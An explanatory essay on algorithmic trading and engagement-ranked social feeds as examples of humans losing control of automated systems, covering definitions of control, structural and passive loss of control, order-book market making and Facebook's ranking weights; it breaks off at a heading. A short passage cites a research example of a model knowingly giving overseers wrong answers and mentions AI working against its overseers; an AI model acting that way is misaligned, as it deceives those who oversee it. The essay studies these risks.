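# Algorithmic trading and engagement-ranked feeds as cases of control lost through success

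## What it means to control a market or a culture, and how control can be lost

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides the timing, price or size of orders. In engagement ranking, a program orders a social media feed by how strongly it predicts people will react to each item, through clicks, comments, shares or viewing time. In both fields, firms gave software decisions that people used to make, and the software did the job well by the firms' own measures. Both are also examples in the literature on losing control of artificial intelligence (AI). *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2010 Flash Crash, which it attributes to quite ordinary trading algorithms that fell into a rapid feedback loop and briefly crashed the stock market. The paper also describes recommender systems as a filter on what a voter learns before voting.

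In both algorithmic trading and engagement-ranked feeds, a system can do what its operator wants (the operator being the firm that builds or runs it and chooses its objective) while people become less able to understand or change the overall result. This can happen even if nothing breaks and nobody intends it. For example, a trading firm could profit from every one of its programs in a market whose movements no participant can explain. Writers disagree about whether anything like this has happened. Some hold that control passed from people to the automated process itself. Others see bad design that better rules would fix, or a shift of power toward the companies that own the systems. The dispute is hard to follow or settle without a definition of control.

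### Control as setting and reaching goals

Most work on AI and loss of control is about controlling a machine. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. A trading firm that can switch off its own programs has control by that definition, whatever the market as a whole is doing.

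Chin and colleagues instead define control in terms of people's goals. People have control when they can set goals that are plausibly attainable, but not bound to come about anyway, and then achieve them reliably. By this definition, people don't control the sunrise, which happens whatever they do, or whether they win a lottery they play honestly. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of such states, and it can be as loose as a small business's wish to stay solvent.

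They also write the definition as a function. Let *g* be a goal and *s* a system, meaning whatever arrangement of people, tools and rules someone uses to pursue it. Then *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes" if *g* is plausible and *s* has a high chance of achieving it. A person or body is in control of *g* if they have access to some *s* for which *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes". A regulator could therefore lose control of a goal such as orderly prices even if its staff, powers and methods stay the same, because trading has changed and the old *s* no longer gives a "yes".

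Chin and colleagues name four requirements for being in control. The first is the ability to set goals and reset them when circumstances change. For example, a traveller stuck in traffic can save a holiday by booking a later flight instead of insisting on the original plan. Resetting can also go wrong, as when a research community slides from wanting good research to wanting many publications.

Control also requires a working loop that repeatedly senses, decides and intervenes. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature, compares it with the setting and turns the heating on or off. Sensing can fail, as when a bus company plans its routes from its timetable app's data and misses the elderly passengers who do not use the app. Deciding can fail when a rule takes its own output as input, like a microphone picking up sound from its own speaker. Intervening can fail when a doctor chooses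 the right drug but obtains it too late. This requirement includes understanding, because a decision-maker needs a good model of whatever it is trying to steer, a point Chin and colleagues take from the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby.

The system also needs enough capacity to respond to changes in its surroundings, which Ashby called requisite variety. Capacity includes speed and volume as well as force. A heater may be too weak for a blizzard, and a thermostat that takes one reading a year is useless however strong the heater. An office that can handle one complaint may be unable to handle a thousand. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice, and only the latter counts as control. On this view, a regulator that has the legal power to halt trading but habitually never uses it has less control than its statute suggests.

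Finally, the parts of the system must work toward roughly the same goals as the whole. The bank Wells Fargo rewarded staff for the number of extra accounts customers opened, and staff responded by creating fake ones. This is an example of Goodhart's law in economics, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once someone has a reason to raise it.

Control in this sense always belongs to someone, at some level. If a delivery driver steals the truck, the driver controls it and the company does not. A shepherd with a dog controls the flock without commanding each sheep. Similarly, traders who no longer choose each order, or editors who no longer choose each headline, have not necessarily lost anything they cared about. They may have given up control of small things and gained control of larger ones. Nobody can check the claim that "humans lost control of the market" until the speaker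 says who lost control, and of which outcome.

The definition is weaker when applied to a culture. Chin and colleagues allow very loose bodies to count as having goals, even the whole field of mathematics, whose aims an observer infers from what mathematicians do. This makes it possible to say that a culture has lost control, but it also lets a critic credit "society" with a goal nobody set and then say it has been lost. Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss at length, hold that outsiders can disturb a political system or a public debate but never control it. Chin and colleagues reply that the gentler methods theorists like these recommend, such as watching how a system works and shaping its conditions, are already a form of control, though an imperfect one. The reply is convincing for a ministry or an exchange, whose aims can be looked up. For a culture, it is safer to ask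 whether particular people or institutions have control, such as a reader who wants to be well informed or a legislature that wants to protect children.

### Failure, misalignment and misuse

Writers on AI risk usually trace a loss of control to a failure, to misalignment or to misuse. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give an example of each in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper. In their example of a failure, which they call a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance. In their example of misalignment, a model gives its overseers confident answers that it knows to be wrong. In their example of misuse, a hacker gets a model to help attack critical infrastructure. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, addresses mistakes, while better oversight and training address misalignment,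 and restricted access and monitoring address misuse. Each remedy assumes a specific place to intervene, whether a component, a model or a user.

The second edition of the international review, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), uses much the same categories as the first. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and puts its chapter on loss of control under malfunctions, a heading that would lead readers to look for something broken.

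Many trading programs and feeds follow fixed rules or maximise a single number, and do not "know" anything in Shah and colleagues' sense, so the idea of misalignment has to be adapted to fit them. Their counterpart to misalignment is usually a proxy objective, a measurable quantity such as clicks that a system maximises in place of what people care about. If a known and feasible change to the objective, or to a rule or safeguard, would remove the harm, the problem is a design failure.

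### Structural risk and passive loss of control

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that the categories of accident and misuse both direct attention to the last step before a harm, either the system that misbehaved or the person who abused it, though the chain of causes is often much longer. They illustrate this with the First World War. On one prominent account, Europe's railways helped to cause and widen the war because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and states acting largely in defence ended up in a general war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates a mechanism without proving that it operated in 1914.

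From this they draw a test, which asks whether the risk would remain if one actor had behaved differently. Changing the conduct of a terrorist or a careless engineer makes the harm much less likely, but in a structural case the risk stays about the same. After an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off. Shah and colleagues later defined a structural harm more strictly, as one that no change to a single person's behaviour, or to a single system's alignment or safety controls, would have prevented. They left such harms out of their own plan because these often call for new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot easily supply.

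Whether a harm seems structural depends on how one describes it. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Had they left it on, she would probably have lived, so one decision explains that death. But a single engineer's objections would not have removed the pressure to trade safety for a smooth demonstration. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an essay co-written by the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, sensibly concludes that structure is a perspective one can take on any risk, not a separate class of risks. So calling a market crash "structural" does not rule out that someone also made a mistake.

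Safety engineers reached a similar idea in a different way. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply to AI a method that safety-critical industries have used for decades. The method covers hazards that arise from interactions between parts as well as from broken parts. Barrett and colleagues note that layered control systems can create risk "even when every component is behaving exactly as intended".

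A related idea in the AI literature is passive loss of control. The 2025 edition of the international review describes this as people delegating important decisions to AI systems and then no longer meaningfully overseeing them. The decisions may be too opaque, complex or fast to oversee, or people may trust the system. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would otherwise choose. In active loss of control, by contrast, the AI system works against its overseers.

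The 2026 edition covers passive loss of control much more briefly. Bengio and colleagues devote their chapter to the active kind and define the passive kind only in a footnote, as the weakening of human control through over-reliance on AI for decisions or other important functions of society. They also reserve "loss of control" for situations in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. This definition would exclude a market that recovers within minutes and a feed that its owner could re-rank the next day.

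*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that "oversight degrades the overseer." Its evidence on over-reliance comes from individuals at work. In one clinical study, doctors who had used AI support for some months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort. These findings make it plausible that a compliance officer or a content moderator would lose skill in the same way, but they do not show that the same would happen to a whole market or a public.

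Writers rely on argument to explain how control could be lost. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes an economy in which each gain in efficiency deepens dependence until people can no longer easily reverse the automation. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) discuss a similar process, which they call gradual disempowerment. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) applies the worry to AI research, where staff now review only a small part of what AI agents do, usually after other agents have checked it.

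Passive and structural loss of control are easy to confuse. If a single firm stops watching its own program out of misplaced trust, the loss is passive, and the firm can fix it simply by assigning someone to watch. The loss becomes structural when a firm that slows down to watch its program would lose business to rivals that don't, and the market would go on as before.

### Four tests

These ideas yield four tests for any claim that control passed from people to an automated process.

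1. The objective test: the operator achieved what it set the system to do, by its own measures.
2. The misuse test: nobody used the system in order to cause the harm, or broke the rules that governed its use.
3. The loss test: a group that one can name has become less able to understand or steer a particular outcome.
4. The single-fix test: correcting one firm or one system would not give that group back what it lost.

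Chin and colleagues mention two booksellers on Amazon whose repricing programs reacted to each other until one book cost more than 23 million dollars. Design failure describes this case well enough, even though it looks as if the sellers lost control of the process. The case fails the objective test because no one could sell a book at that price, so the programs did not achieve what the sellers wanted. It also fails the single-fix test because a price ceiling in either program would have stopped the climb.

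The misuse test is hard to apply to an operator that knows of a harmful side effect and carries on. A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that the law recognizes several grades between intent and pure accident, including known side effects, recklessness and negligence. An operator in one of these middle grades may pass the misuse test as worded, but what it knew supports the view that control moved to the owners.

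Chin and colleagues cite an argument by Lee that people cannot lose control they never had. Showing a loss of control therefore requires evidence, not just an assumption, that supervisors once understood the market or that readers once steered the press. Understanding and steering are also separate abilities. A supervisor may reconstruct a crash months later and still be unable to stop the next one, or may be able to halt trading without knowing why prices fell.

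Under the single-fix test, a rule that binds every firm at once counts as more than a single fix. But if a regulator can write such a rule and it works, the regulator still controls that outcome, and the claim that humans have lost control is wrong at the regulator's level.

A claim that passes all four tests describes a structural transfer, in which control passes from people to an automated process while every part works as its operator intended. "Control drift through success" adds that each successful step of automation leaves people less able than before to understand or change the overall outcome. This is a hypothesis, not an established theory, and existing scales of loss fit it poorly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises a scale by Stix and colleagues that grades loss of control by how severe it is and how hard it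 is to interrupt. Its three degrees cover losses that are mild and brief, severe but brief, and both severe and lasting. None of them describes a slow drift, which would be mild at any given moment but hard to reverse.

Evidence would support the hypothesis only if it showed that the loss of control grew as automation spread, and did so because the automation worked, for instance because staff lost skills they no longer used or because competition kept firms from going slower than their rivals. Evidence that supervisors or users became better at explaining and changing outcomes as automation spread would count against the hypothesis.

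## How trading was automated and what it gave the firms that did it

Whether automation caused anyone to lose control of a market depends partly on what people did there before, and on whether the programs that replaced them did what their operators wanted. Both are easier to judge knowing how an exchange matches buyers with sellers.

### The order book

Most stock and futures exchanges keep an order book, a live list of offers to buy and sell. Each offer, or limit order, states a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. The highest price any buyer offers is the bid, the lowest price any seller will take is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. The midpoint between the bid and the ask is a rough measure of what the share is worth at that moment. The exchange ranks offers by price, and ranks offers at the same price by time of arrival, which gives an advantage to traders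 whose offers arrive first.

*Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) gives an example with Microsoft shares. The bid is $24.062 and the ask is $24.069, a spread of seven-tenths of a cent. A buyer then orders 2,000 shares at up to $24.08. The exchange fills the order starting with the cheapest offer to sell, and each seller gets the price they posted. Only 1,700 shares are on offer at or below $24.08, so the other 300 shares of the order stay in the book as an offer to buy at $24.08. That offer is now the bid and the lowest remaining ask is $24.09, so the order has raised the midpoint between the bid and the ask by about two cents.

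This buyer paid more to trade at once. A more patient buyer could have posted an offer below the ask and waited, at the risk that no seller would come. Liquidity is the ease with which people can trade without paying much to do so or moving the price. *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) describes the first buyer as consuming liquidity and the second as providing it. Much of the argument over automation is about who provides liquidity and at what cost.

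### What people did before

Traders once stood in pits and bought and sold with hand signals. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (working paper, 2008; *Journal of Finance*, 2011), Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld describe two ways a pension fund could have bought 30,000 shares of IBM before trading was automated. It could ask a broker to find one seller for the whole amount, or hire a floor broker to stand at the IBM post on the New York Stock Exchange and buy a little at a time through the day, using his judgment to avoid driving the price up.

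Each stock on that exchange had a specialist responsible for its quotes. Specialists published the best bid and ask by hand and carried out most trades manually, and by 2002 their clerks were typing from open to close and barely keeping up. Market makers, the traders who continually offer both to buy and to sell, often held privileges such as a place on the trading floor. In return, according to *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2013), they typically had to stand ready to trade at all times, and exchanges limited how far they could take other people's offers for their own profit. In currencies and bonds, dealers at banks did a similar job by quoting prices to clients, often by telephone.

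Execution algorithms, as the Dutch markets regulator (AFM) calls them in *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, took over the floor broker's work. A person decides what to buy, then the program chooses when to send each piece of the order, at what price and in what size. It may try to match the day's average price, weighted by trade size, and may vary its pattern at random so that others cannot detect it. If a share trades on several exchanges, a router picks which one to use.

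The regulator uses the term "trading algorithm" only for a program that also makes the investment decision. Market-making programs took over the specialist's job of quoting prices. Arbitrage programs look for price gaps. If one exchange has an offer to sell a share at $20.00 while another has an offer to buy it at $20.01, the program buys on the first, sells on the second and keeps a cent a share before fees.

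Many of these programs depend on reacting faster than rivals, which makes them high-frequency traders. *What do we know about high frequency trading*, a review partly funded by the large trading firm Citadel, describes firms that trade hundreds or thousands of times a day and typically hold a position for seconds or minutes.

### Inside a market-making program

Suppose a program makes a market in a share worth about $20. It first reads the exchange's data feed, which reports each change to the order book. From this it calculates a few numbers, such as how many shares traders are offering to buy or sell at each price and which way the price has moved in the last few seconds.

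Next, the algorithm estimates what the share will be worth very soon, for example the midpoint one second from now. At the firms the AFM studied in 2022, this was the part that used machine learning. A firm trains a model on many past examples of the order book, each paired with the price that followed. Training adjusts the weight given to each input to improve the model's predictions. The models relied mainly on the order book and did not use the company's sales, debts or prospects.

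The program then posts an offer to buy 100 shares at $19.99 and an offer to sell 100 at $20.01. If other traders accept both, the firm earns two cents a share, or $2.

Usually only one side trades at first, which leaves the firm holding shares it does not want, or owing shares it has sold without owning them. Guéant (2016), in *Optimal market making*, explains that market makers therefore skew their quotes to limit the risk. In a widely cited model by Avellaneda and Stoikov, on which Guéant builds, the program centres its quotes on an adjusted price *r* instead of its estimate of value *s*:

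*r* = *s* − *q*γσ²(*T* − *t*)

Here *q* is the number of shares the firm holds, γ is how strongly it dislikes risk, σ² is how much the price tends to vary, and *T* − *t* is the time left until trading ends. If the firm holds 1,000 shares and γσ²(*T* − *t*) is $0.00001, then *r* is one cent below *s*. The quotes move from $19.99 and $20.01 to $19.98 and $20.00, which makes buyers more likely to trade with the firm and sellers less likely, so the holding tends to shrink. When the firm owes shares, *q* is negative and the quotes move up.

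Finally, the program cancels its offers when its estimate changes. Suppose good news raises the share's value to $20.05 while the offer to sell 100 shares at $20.01 is still in the book. A faster trader can take the offer and gain four cents a share, and the market maker loses $4, as much as it earns from two successful rounds of buying and selling. *Market Making with Stochastic Liquidity Demand* (2021) models a program that withdraws any untraded orders shortly before it posts each new pair of quotes. Because of such cancellations, most orders never lead to a trade. Hendershott and colleagues quote a Nasdaq executive who said in 2007 that customers had once sent one order for each trade, and that the ratio had since risen to 20, 30 and finally 50 to one.

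In this loop, the program only has to predict the next second or so slightly better than its rivals, and be able to withdraw quickly when a prediction is wrong. It does not need a model of the market as a whole.

### Spreads, prices and profits

Exchange records do not show whether a person or a program sent an order, so Hendershott and colleagues measured algorithmic trading by the number of electronic messages relative to the value traded. In the largest New York stocks, messages rose from about 35 a minute in early 2001 to about 250 by the end of 2005, and spreads fell over the same years. This correlation alone is weak evidence that algorithms narrowed spreads, because cheaper trading could have attracted the algorithms.

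In 2003, however, the exchange stopped relying on specialists to publish the best bid and ask by hand and had software do it whenever the book changed. Six stocks switched on 29 January, more than 200 others followed over the next two months, and the rest switched on 27 May. Programs could now respond to changes almost immediately, and message traffic in the most active stocks rose by about 50%. The staggered switch worked much like an experiment because it let Hendershott and colleagues compare stocks that had switched with stocks that had not, in a sample of 1,082.

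Among the largest fifth of companies, the gap between the midpoint and the quoted price narrowed by 0.50 basis points (hundredths of a percent), and the gap between the midpoint and the price people actually paid or received narrowed by 0.17. Algorithms had no significant effect in smaller companies' stocks, although the test was weaker there because most of those stocks switched at the same time. The number of shares on offer at the best price fell, but by too little to cancel the gain for most traders.

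A saving of 0.17 basis points is about eight cents for someone buying 100 shares at $45.90, the average price among the largest companies. This came from one change to the exchange's software, and the total saving from automation could be much larger. It is still good evidence that algorithms helped cause the improvement in liquidity.

Hendershott and colleagues also examined how the gains were divided. Suppose a buyer pays $20.01 when the midpoint is $20.00, and five minutes later the midpoint is $20.006. The buyer paid one cent above the midpoint, but the seller keeps only 0.4 cents of it because the price rose by 0.6 cents after the sale. The effective spread equals the realised spread, which the liquidity supplier keeps, plus the price impact, which it loses to better-informed traders. After the switch, the price impact fell sharply and the realised spread rose. Algorithms had become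 better at avoiding bad trades, and the firms that ran them passed on some of the benefit and kept the rest.

This surprised the researchers, who had expected competition to reduce suppliers' revenue. They suggest that few firms had good algorithms at first, because they take time and money to build. Over 2001 to 2005 as a whole, more algorithmic trading was associated with lower revenue per trade, which is consistent with competition increasing over time.

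Brogaard and colleagues studied price discovery, the process by which new information gets into prices. Their 2014 paper in the *Review of Financial Studies* used Nasdaq records from 2008 and 2009 that identified 26 high-frequency firms' trades in 120 stocks. They treated each price as the sum of an efficient value, which changes only when new information arrives, and a temporary error. They then estimated, second by second, whether the firms' buying and selling went in the same direction as changes in the efficient value or in the error.

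Overall, the firms traded in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary errors, including on the most volatile days. In large stocks, $10,000 of unexpected net buying by these firms was associated with a rise of 0.21 basis points in the efficient value. Their trades predicted prices over less than three or four seconds. This helps make prices accurate, but an investor who holds shares for years gains very little from a price that is right a few seconds sooner. Such an investor benefits more from the reduction in temporary errors, since they might otherwise buy during a brief spike.

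Themis Trading (2013), a broker critical of high-frequency trading, objected that the study rested on incomplete and subjective data. This criticism is partly fair, because Nasdaq decided which firms to label as high-frequency and left out large banks such as Goldman Sachs that combine such trading with other business. Brogaard and colleagues acknowledge this, and that nobody knows how the other traders would have behaved without the fast ones. Later research points the same way as the study. According to an abstract from Imperial College London, high-frequency traders account for 60 to 80% of price discovery, mainly through the offers they post in the order book.

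Brogaard and colleagues estimated that the firms earned positive trading revenue after fees when they took other traders' offers. When they posted their own, the spread and the rebates that exchanges pay for supplying liquidity more than covered their losses to better-informed traders. An earlier AFM review, reported by Mondo Visione, describes the business as earning very small margins on very large volumes. On this evidence, algorithmic trading passes the objective test, since the programs did what their operators built them to do.

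Ordinary investors gained from automation too. Brogaard and colleagues cite a study by Malinova, Park and Riordan of an exchange that changed its fees for electronic messages. High-frequency firms cut back their activity, and trading then became more expensive for retail investors and others.

### Who did not gain

Floor brokers and specialists lost most of their work. Investors' losses are less visible. Brogaard and colleagues found that high-frequency firms impose costs on the investors they trade with, because the firms tend to buy just before the price rises and sell just before it falls. Anyone who posts an offer and cannot update it quickly can lose money this way. Critics regard the resulting race for speed as a flaw in market rules.

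Investors in small companies got less of the benefit. In the sample Brogaard and colleagues studied, high-frequency firms accounted for about 42% of trading volume in large stocks but only 18% in small ones, where spreads were roughly eight times wider as a percentage of the price.

Large investors such as pension funds pay narrower spreads, but their big orders leave patterns that other programs can detect. The AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) describes how an algorithm can learn to buy ahead of a large order and push up the price before the fund has finished buying. The fund may respond by splitting its orders further or by moving to less transparent venues. The AFM presents this as a risk that needs more study and does not estimate what it costs funds today.

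Markets also gave up the old trading obligations. High-frequency firms received no special privileges, so exchanges had no clear basis for requiring them to keep trading when conditions turned bad. Brogaard and colleagues found that these firms did supply liquidity on volatile days and around economic news, though they were not obliged to. They did not settle whether the old duties were worth their drawbacks, which included monopoly pricing and less innovation.

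### How much trading is automated

Estimates of the share of trading that is algorithmic vary with the definition. Some are based on the value traded and others on the number of transactions. Most include execution algorithms, which only carry out orders, so a pension fund's order can count as algorithmic even if a committee decided on it. A high share therefore does not show that programs choose the investments.

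Algorithms account for about 60 to 73% of share trading in the United States, 40 to 50% in Europe, and more than 70% of futures trading, according to JP Morgan and Bloomberg estimates that The TRADE's *Beyond the Data* attributes to a 2022 survey by the Bank for International Settlements. *Regulatory Considerations Regarding Accelerated Use of AI in Securities Markets*, a technical note from the International Monetary Fund (Lim, Singh and Stobo, 2025), gives compatible estimates for the end of 2024, which are around 30% or higher in every region it covers and highest in the United States. In the Netherlands, algorithms accounted for 74% of transactions, according to RegAlert's *AFM Market Watch 8* (2023). In India, they dominate every segment of the National Stock Exchange, according to Business Standard's *Trading with machine*.

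The figures for currencies are less precise. The market turns over about $9.5 trillion a day, and *Algos Are 'Dominating' Buy-Side Currency Trading, Report Says* (Johnson, 2026) describes growing use of algorithms by investors. About a quarter of investors' trading desks use, or plan to use, specialist firms such as XTX and Citadel Securities instead of or alongside banks. Algorithmic trading in government bonds is even harder to measure, partly because much of the trading is between dealers and clients and never reaches a central order book. The IMF presentation *Advances in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows algorithmic trading spreading across asset classes in the United States, and a few participants tend to account for much of the activity where algorithms dominate.

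### Machine learning and language models

Machine learning was routine in algorithmic trading before the recent wave of language models. At four major Dutch firms that trade with their own money, 80 to 100% of the algorithms for liquid products such as shares and futures relied on it, according to the regulator AFM's *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*. The models predicted prices, and the surrounding program could respond with only a limited set of actions, such as changing or cancelling an order. In 2022 AFM found no reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which action to take, though some firms expected to use it soon.

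By April 2026, the AFM described a wider range of uses. Brokers were using AI to choose between exchanges and to decide how fast to release a large order. Market makers were using models that keep learning to forecast prices and the flow of orders, and some inferred the price of one asset from the prices of others. Raw speed was starting to matter less than the quality of the model and the computing power behind it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (Abbas, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI content appeared in 19% of patent applications on algorithmic trading in 2017 and in more than half each year since 2020.

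Firms mostly use language models to turn news, company filings and transcripts of executives' calls with analysts into summaries or signals for other models, rather than to place orders. Lim and colleagues cite a finding by the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body for market regulators, that financial firms use generative AI mainly for internal tasks such as automating routine work and managing risk. They also reproduce a 2024 survey of 150 asset managers, in which 40% used AI to analyse large datasets, 25% used it in investment decisions, and 29% did not use it in their investment process.

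Hedge funds have gone further. The Senate Homeland Security Committee (2024) found that some had used machine learning to assist trading decisions for years. Most of the industry still seems to use AI to assist people rather than to trade on its own. The AFM reported in 2026 that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was not widespread and that human approval was typically still required. An agent also cannot reach an exchange directly, because brokers and exchanges control access. Regulators expect more autonomy, and IOSCO's May 2026 supervisory toolkit already covers AI agents (Regulation Tomorrow, *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets*, 2026).

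At a market-making firm, people still choose what the program should maximise, which data it learns from, how large a position it may hold and when a new model is ready to trade. At most pension funds and asset managers, they also still choose the investments. But in the most liquid markets, people have largely stopped deciding on individual orders.

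## How engagement ranking works and what it gave the platforms

Newspaper editors choose what goes on the front page for all their readers. Until 2016, Twitter and Instagram showed people posts from the accounts they followed, newest first, without choosing among them. With engagement ranking, a program chooses posts separately for each person at each visit. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says it ranks posts because most people have more waiting than they could look through in one session.

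### From candidate posts to a feed

The "For You" feed on X (formerly Twitter) is a good example because X has published much of the code behind it. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces what happens when someone opens the app. The system first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. A component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another called Phoenix searches posts from other accounts. Phoenix turns the user's history into a list of numbers, does the same for each post, and picks the posts whose numbers are most similar to the user's.

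Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked. Next, a model estimates how likely this user is to react to each remaining post in each of about sixty ways, such as liking it, replying, or reporting it to moderators. The system combines those estimates into one score per post, adjusts the scores and sorts the posts. It shows about 35 posts but keeps the top 50, because a later safety check may remove some. That check is stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so X may show a post to its author's followers and hide it from everyone else.

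Finally, the app records what the user does, and each record becomes a training example that pairs the user's history and a post with the user's reaction. X trains its model continuously, according to helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*. The model therefore learns largely from reactions to posts that an earlier version of it selected.

Facebook's process is similar. Meta says it gathers posts from a user's friends, groups and pages, uses thousands of signals to make predictions with more than 100 models, and combines the results into a "relevance score". Some of the models predict whether the user would say in a survey that a post was worth their time. A ranking program can succeed by predicting one person's next reaction, without a model of public debate, just as a market-making program only has to predict prices for the next second or so.

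### The scoring formula

The core of the score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ *w*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ

For each kind of reaction *i*, *p*ᵢ is the predicted probability that this user will react to this post in that way, and *w*ᵢ is the weight the platform gives that reaction. The sign Σ means adding up the results.

Facebook's weights from 2018 became public in 2021, when journalists obtained internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee. A like was worth 1 point, and an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5. Accounts of the other values differ. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports 30 points each for a "significant" comment and for accepting an event invitation. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz) also gives 30 for a significant comment, which had to contain at least about five different words, but only 15 for accepting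 an invitation. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* gives comments 15 to 30 points depending on length, so 15 is a reasonable value for a short one.

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of commenting on it. If the feed's ranking formula gives 1 point for a like and 15 for a comment, the photo scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 15 = 0.25. A post about a parking dispute has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.04 × 1 + 0.03 × 15 = 0.49 and ranks higher, although the user is more likely to react to the photo.

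The two posts would tie if a comment were worth 3 points. Below that, the photo ranks higher, and at 30 points the dispute leads by 0.94 to 0.40. Changing the weight does not change the predictions. Predicting reactions is a technical problem, and a platform can check its predictions against what users do, but data on clicks and comments cannot determine how much a comment should count.

Facebook also multiplied the points by a number that depended on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group or 0.3 for strangers. A stranger's 15-point comment was therefore worth 4.5 points. The example above leaves out this multiplier and simplifies how Facebook used the points. Facebook used them to measure how much interaction the feed produced, and its formula for ranking individual posts had many more terms.

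### Who chose the objectives, and why

Platforms have changed what they maximise several times. YouTube's recommendations at first favoured videos that people clicked on, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 the company switched to watch time, reasoning that people who keep watching a video probably wanted to see it. Its managers also set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day, which YouTube reached in 2016.

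Facebook made its best-known change in January 2018, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told product managers to help people interact with friends and family instead of helping them find relevant content. He publicly cited research that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than contact with others, and predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook. Mosseri (2018), who ran the News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would favour posts that people would want to discuss with their friends. He told CNN that Facebook had slightly overvalued time and undervalued "meaningful interactions".

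The company had another motive, which it did not publicise. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and according to the documents Hagey and Horwitz obtained, staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. A data scientist later wrote that the teams who studied the decline "never really figured out why" it happened.

Staff chose the new weights in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and ran experiments in which some posts received a few extra likes or comments. They used the results to estimate how much each kind of feedback encouraged people to post again. The weights therefore reflected both what users valued and what would keep them posting, and the documents do not separate the two.

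Facebook kept changing the weights. It had counted an emoji reaction as five likes since 2017, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. After staff found that the formula rewarded angry and divisive posts, the company cut the "angry" reaction to 1.5 points and then, in late 2020, to zero. Metz quotes a July 2020 proposal showing that staff asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend to outsiders.

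Short videos made viewing behaviour more important. On an app that plays one video at a time, users who never tap a button still give evidence of their interests by watching to the end or swiping away after two seconds. An internal TikTok document that leaked in 2021 described a weighted sum much like Facebook's, with a term for expected playing time. TikTok wanted more daily users and had chosen to maximise how often people came back and how long they stayed. Meta's models now also predict how long users will watch a video and whether they will look at a post or scroll past it.

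In each of these cases, executives or their staff knowingly chose the objective. They changed it when a measure stopped serving them, either because creators had learned to exploit it or because business metrics had declined.

### What the platforms gained

By most of Facebook's own measures, the 2018 change worked. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests that August, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Metz cites an internal note from November 2019 that lists revenue and time spent looking at the News Feed among the gains. Both accounts could be right if people spent more time on the feed and less on the rest of Facebook, but the documents do not show whether this happened.

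The gains were uneven and did not last. In April 2018 Facebook found that the new metric was reducing daily use on Android phones in India. By the end of September the company was giving more weight to video in 11 countries. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that maximising meaningful interactions was no longer an effective way to get people to visit more often.

Some publishers lost traffic after the change, and Facebook had warned that many would lose readers. Hagey and Horwitz cite figures from the measurement firm Comscore showing that traffic in the first half of 2018 fell by 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News and 46% at Breitbart, compared with the previous six months.

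Facebook earned nearly all of its $86 billion of revenue in 2020 by selling its users' attention to advertisers. In the second quarter of 2025, Meta's advertising revenue was $46.6 billion, up 22% on a year earlier, according to PPC Land (2026). Meta told investors that improved recommendations had raised time spent by 5% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram in that quarter. The increases in time spent are better evidence of ranking's effect than revenue is, because revenue also depends on the price of advertisements and on the separate systems that choose which ones to show.

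Engagement ranking therefore met its objective at Facebook if that objective was interaction, daily use or revenue. Zuckerberg said publicly that his objective was to make people's time on Facebook more valuable to them. Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many thought the quality of their feeds had fallen, so the change was at best a partial success by his stated objective.

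### X's published code

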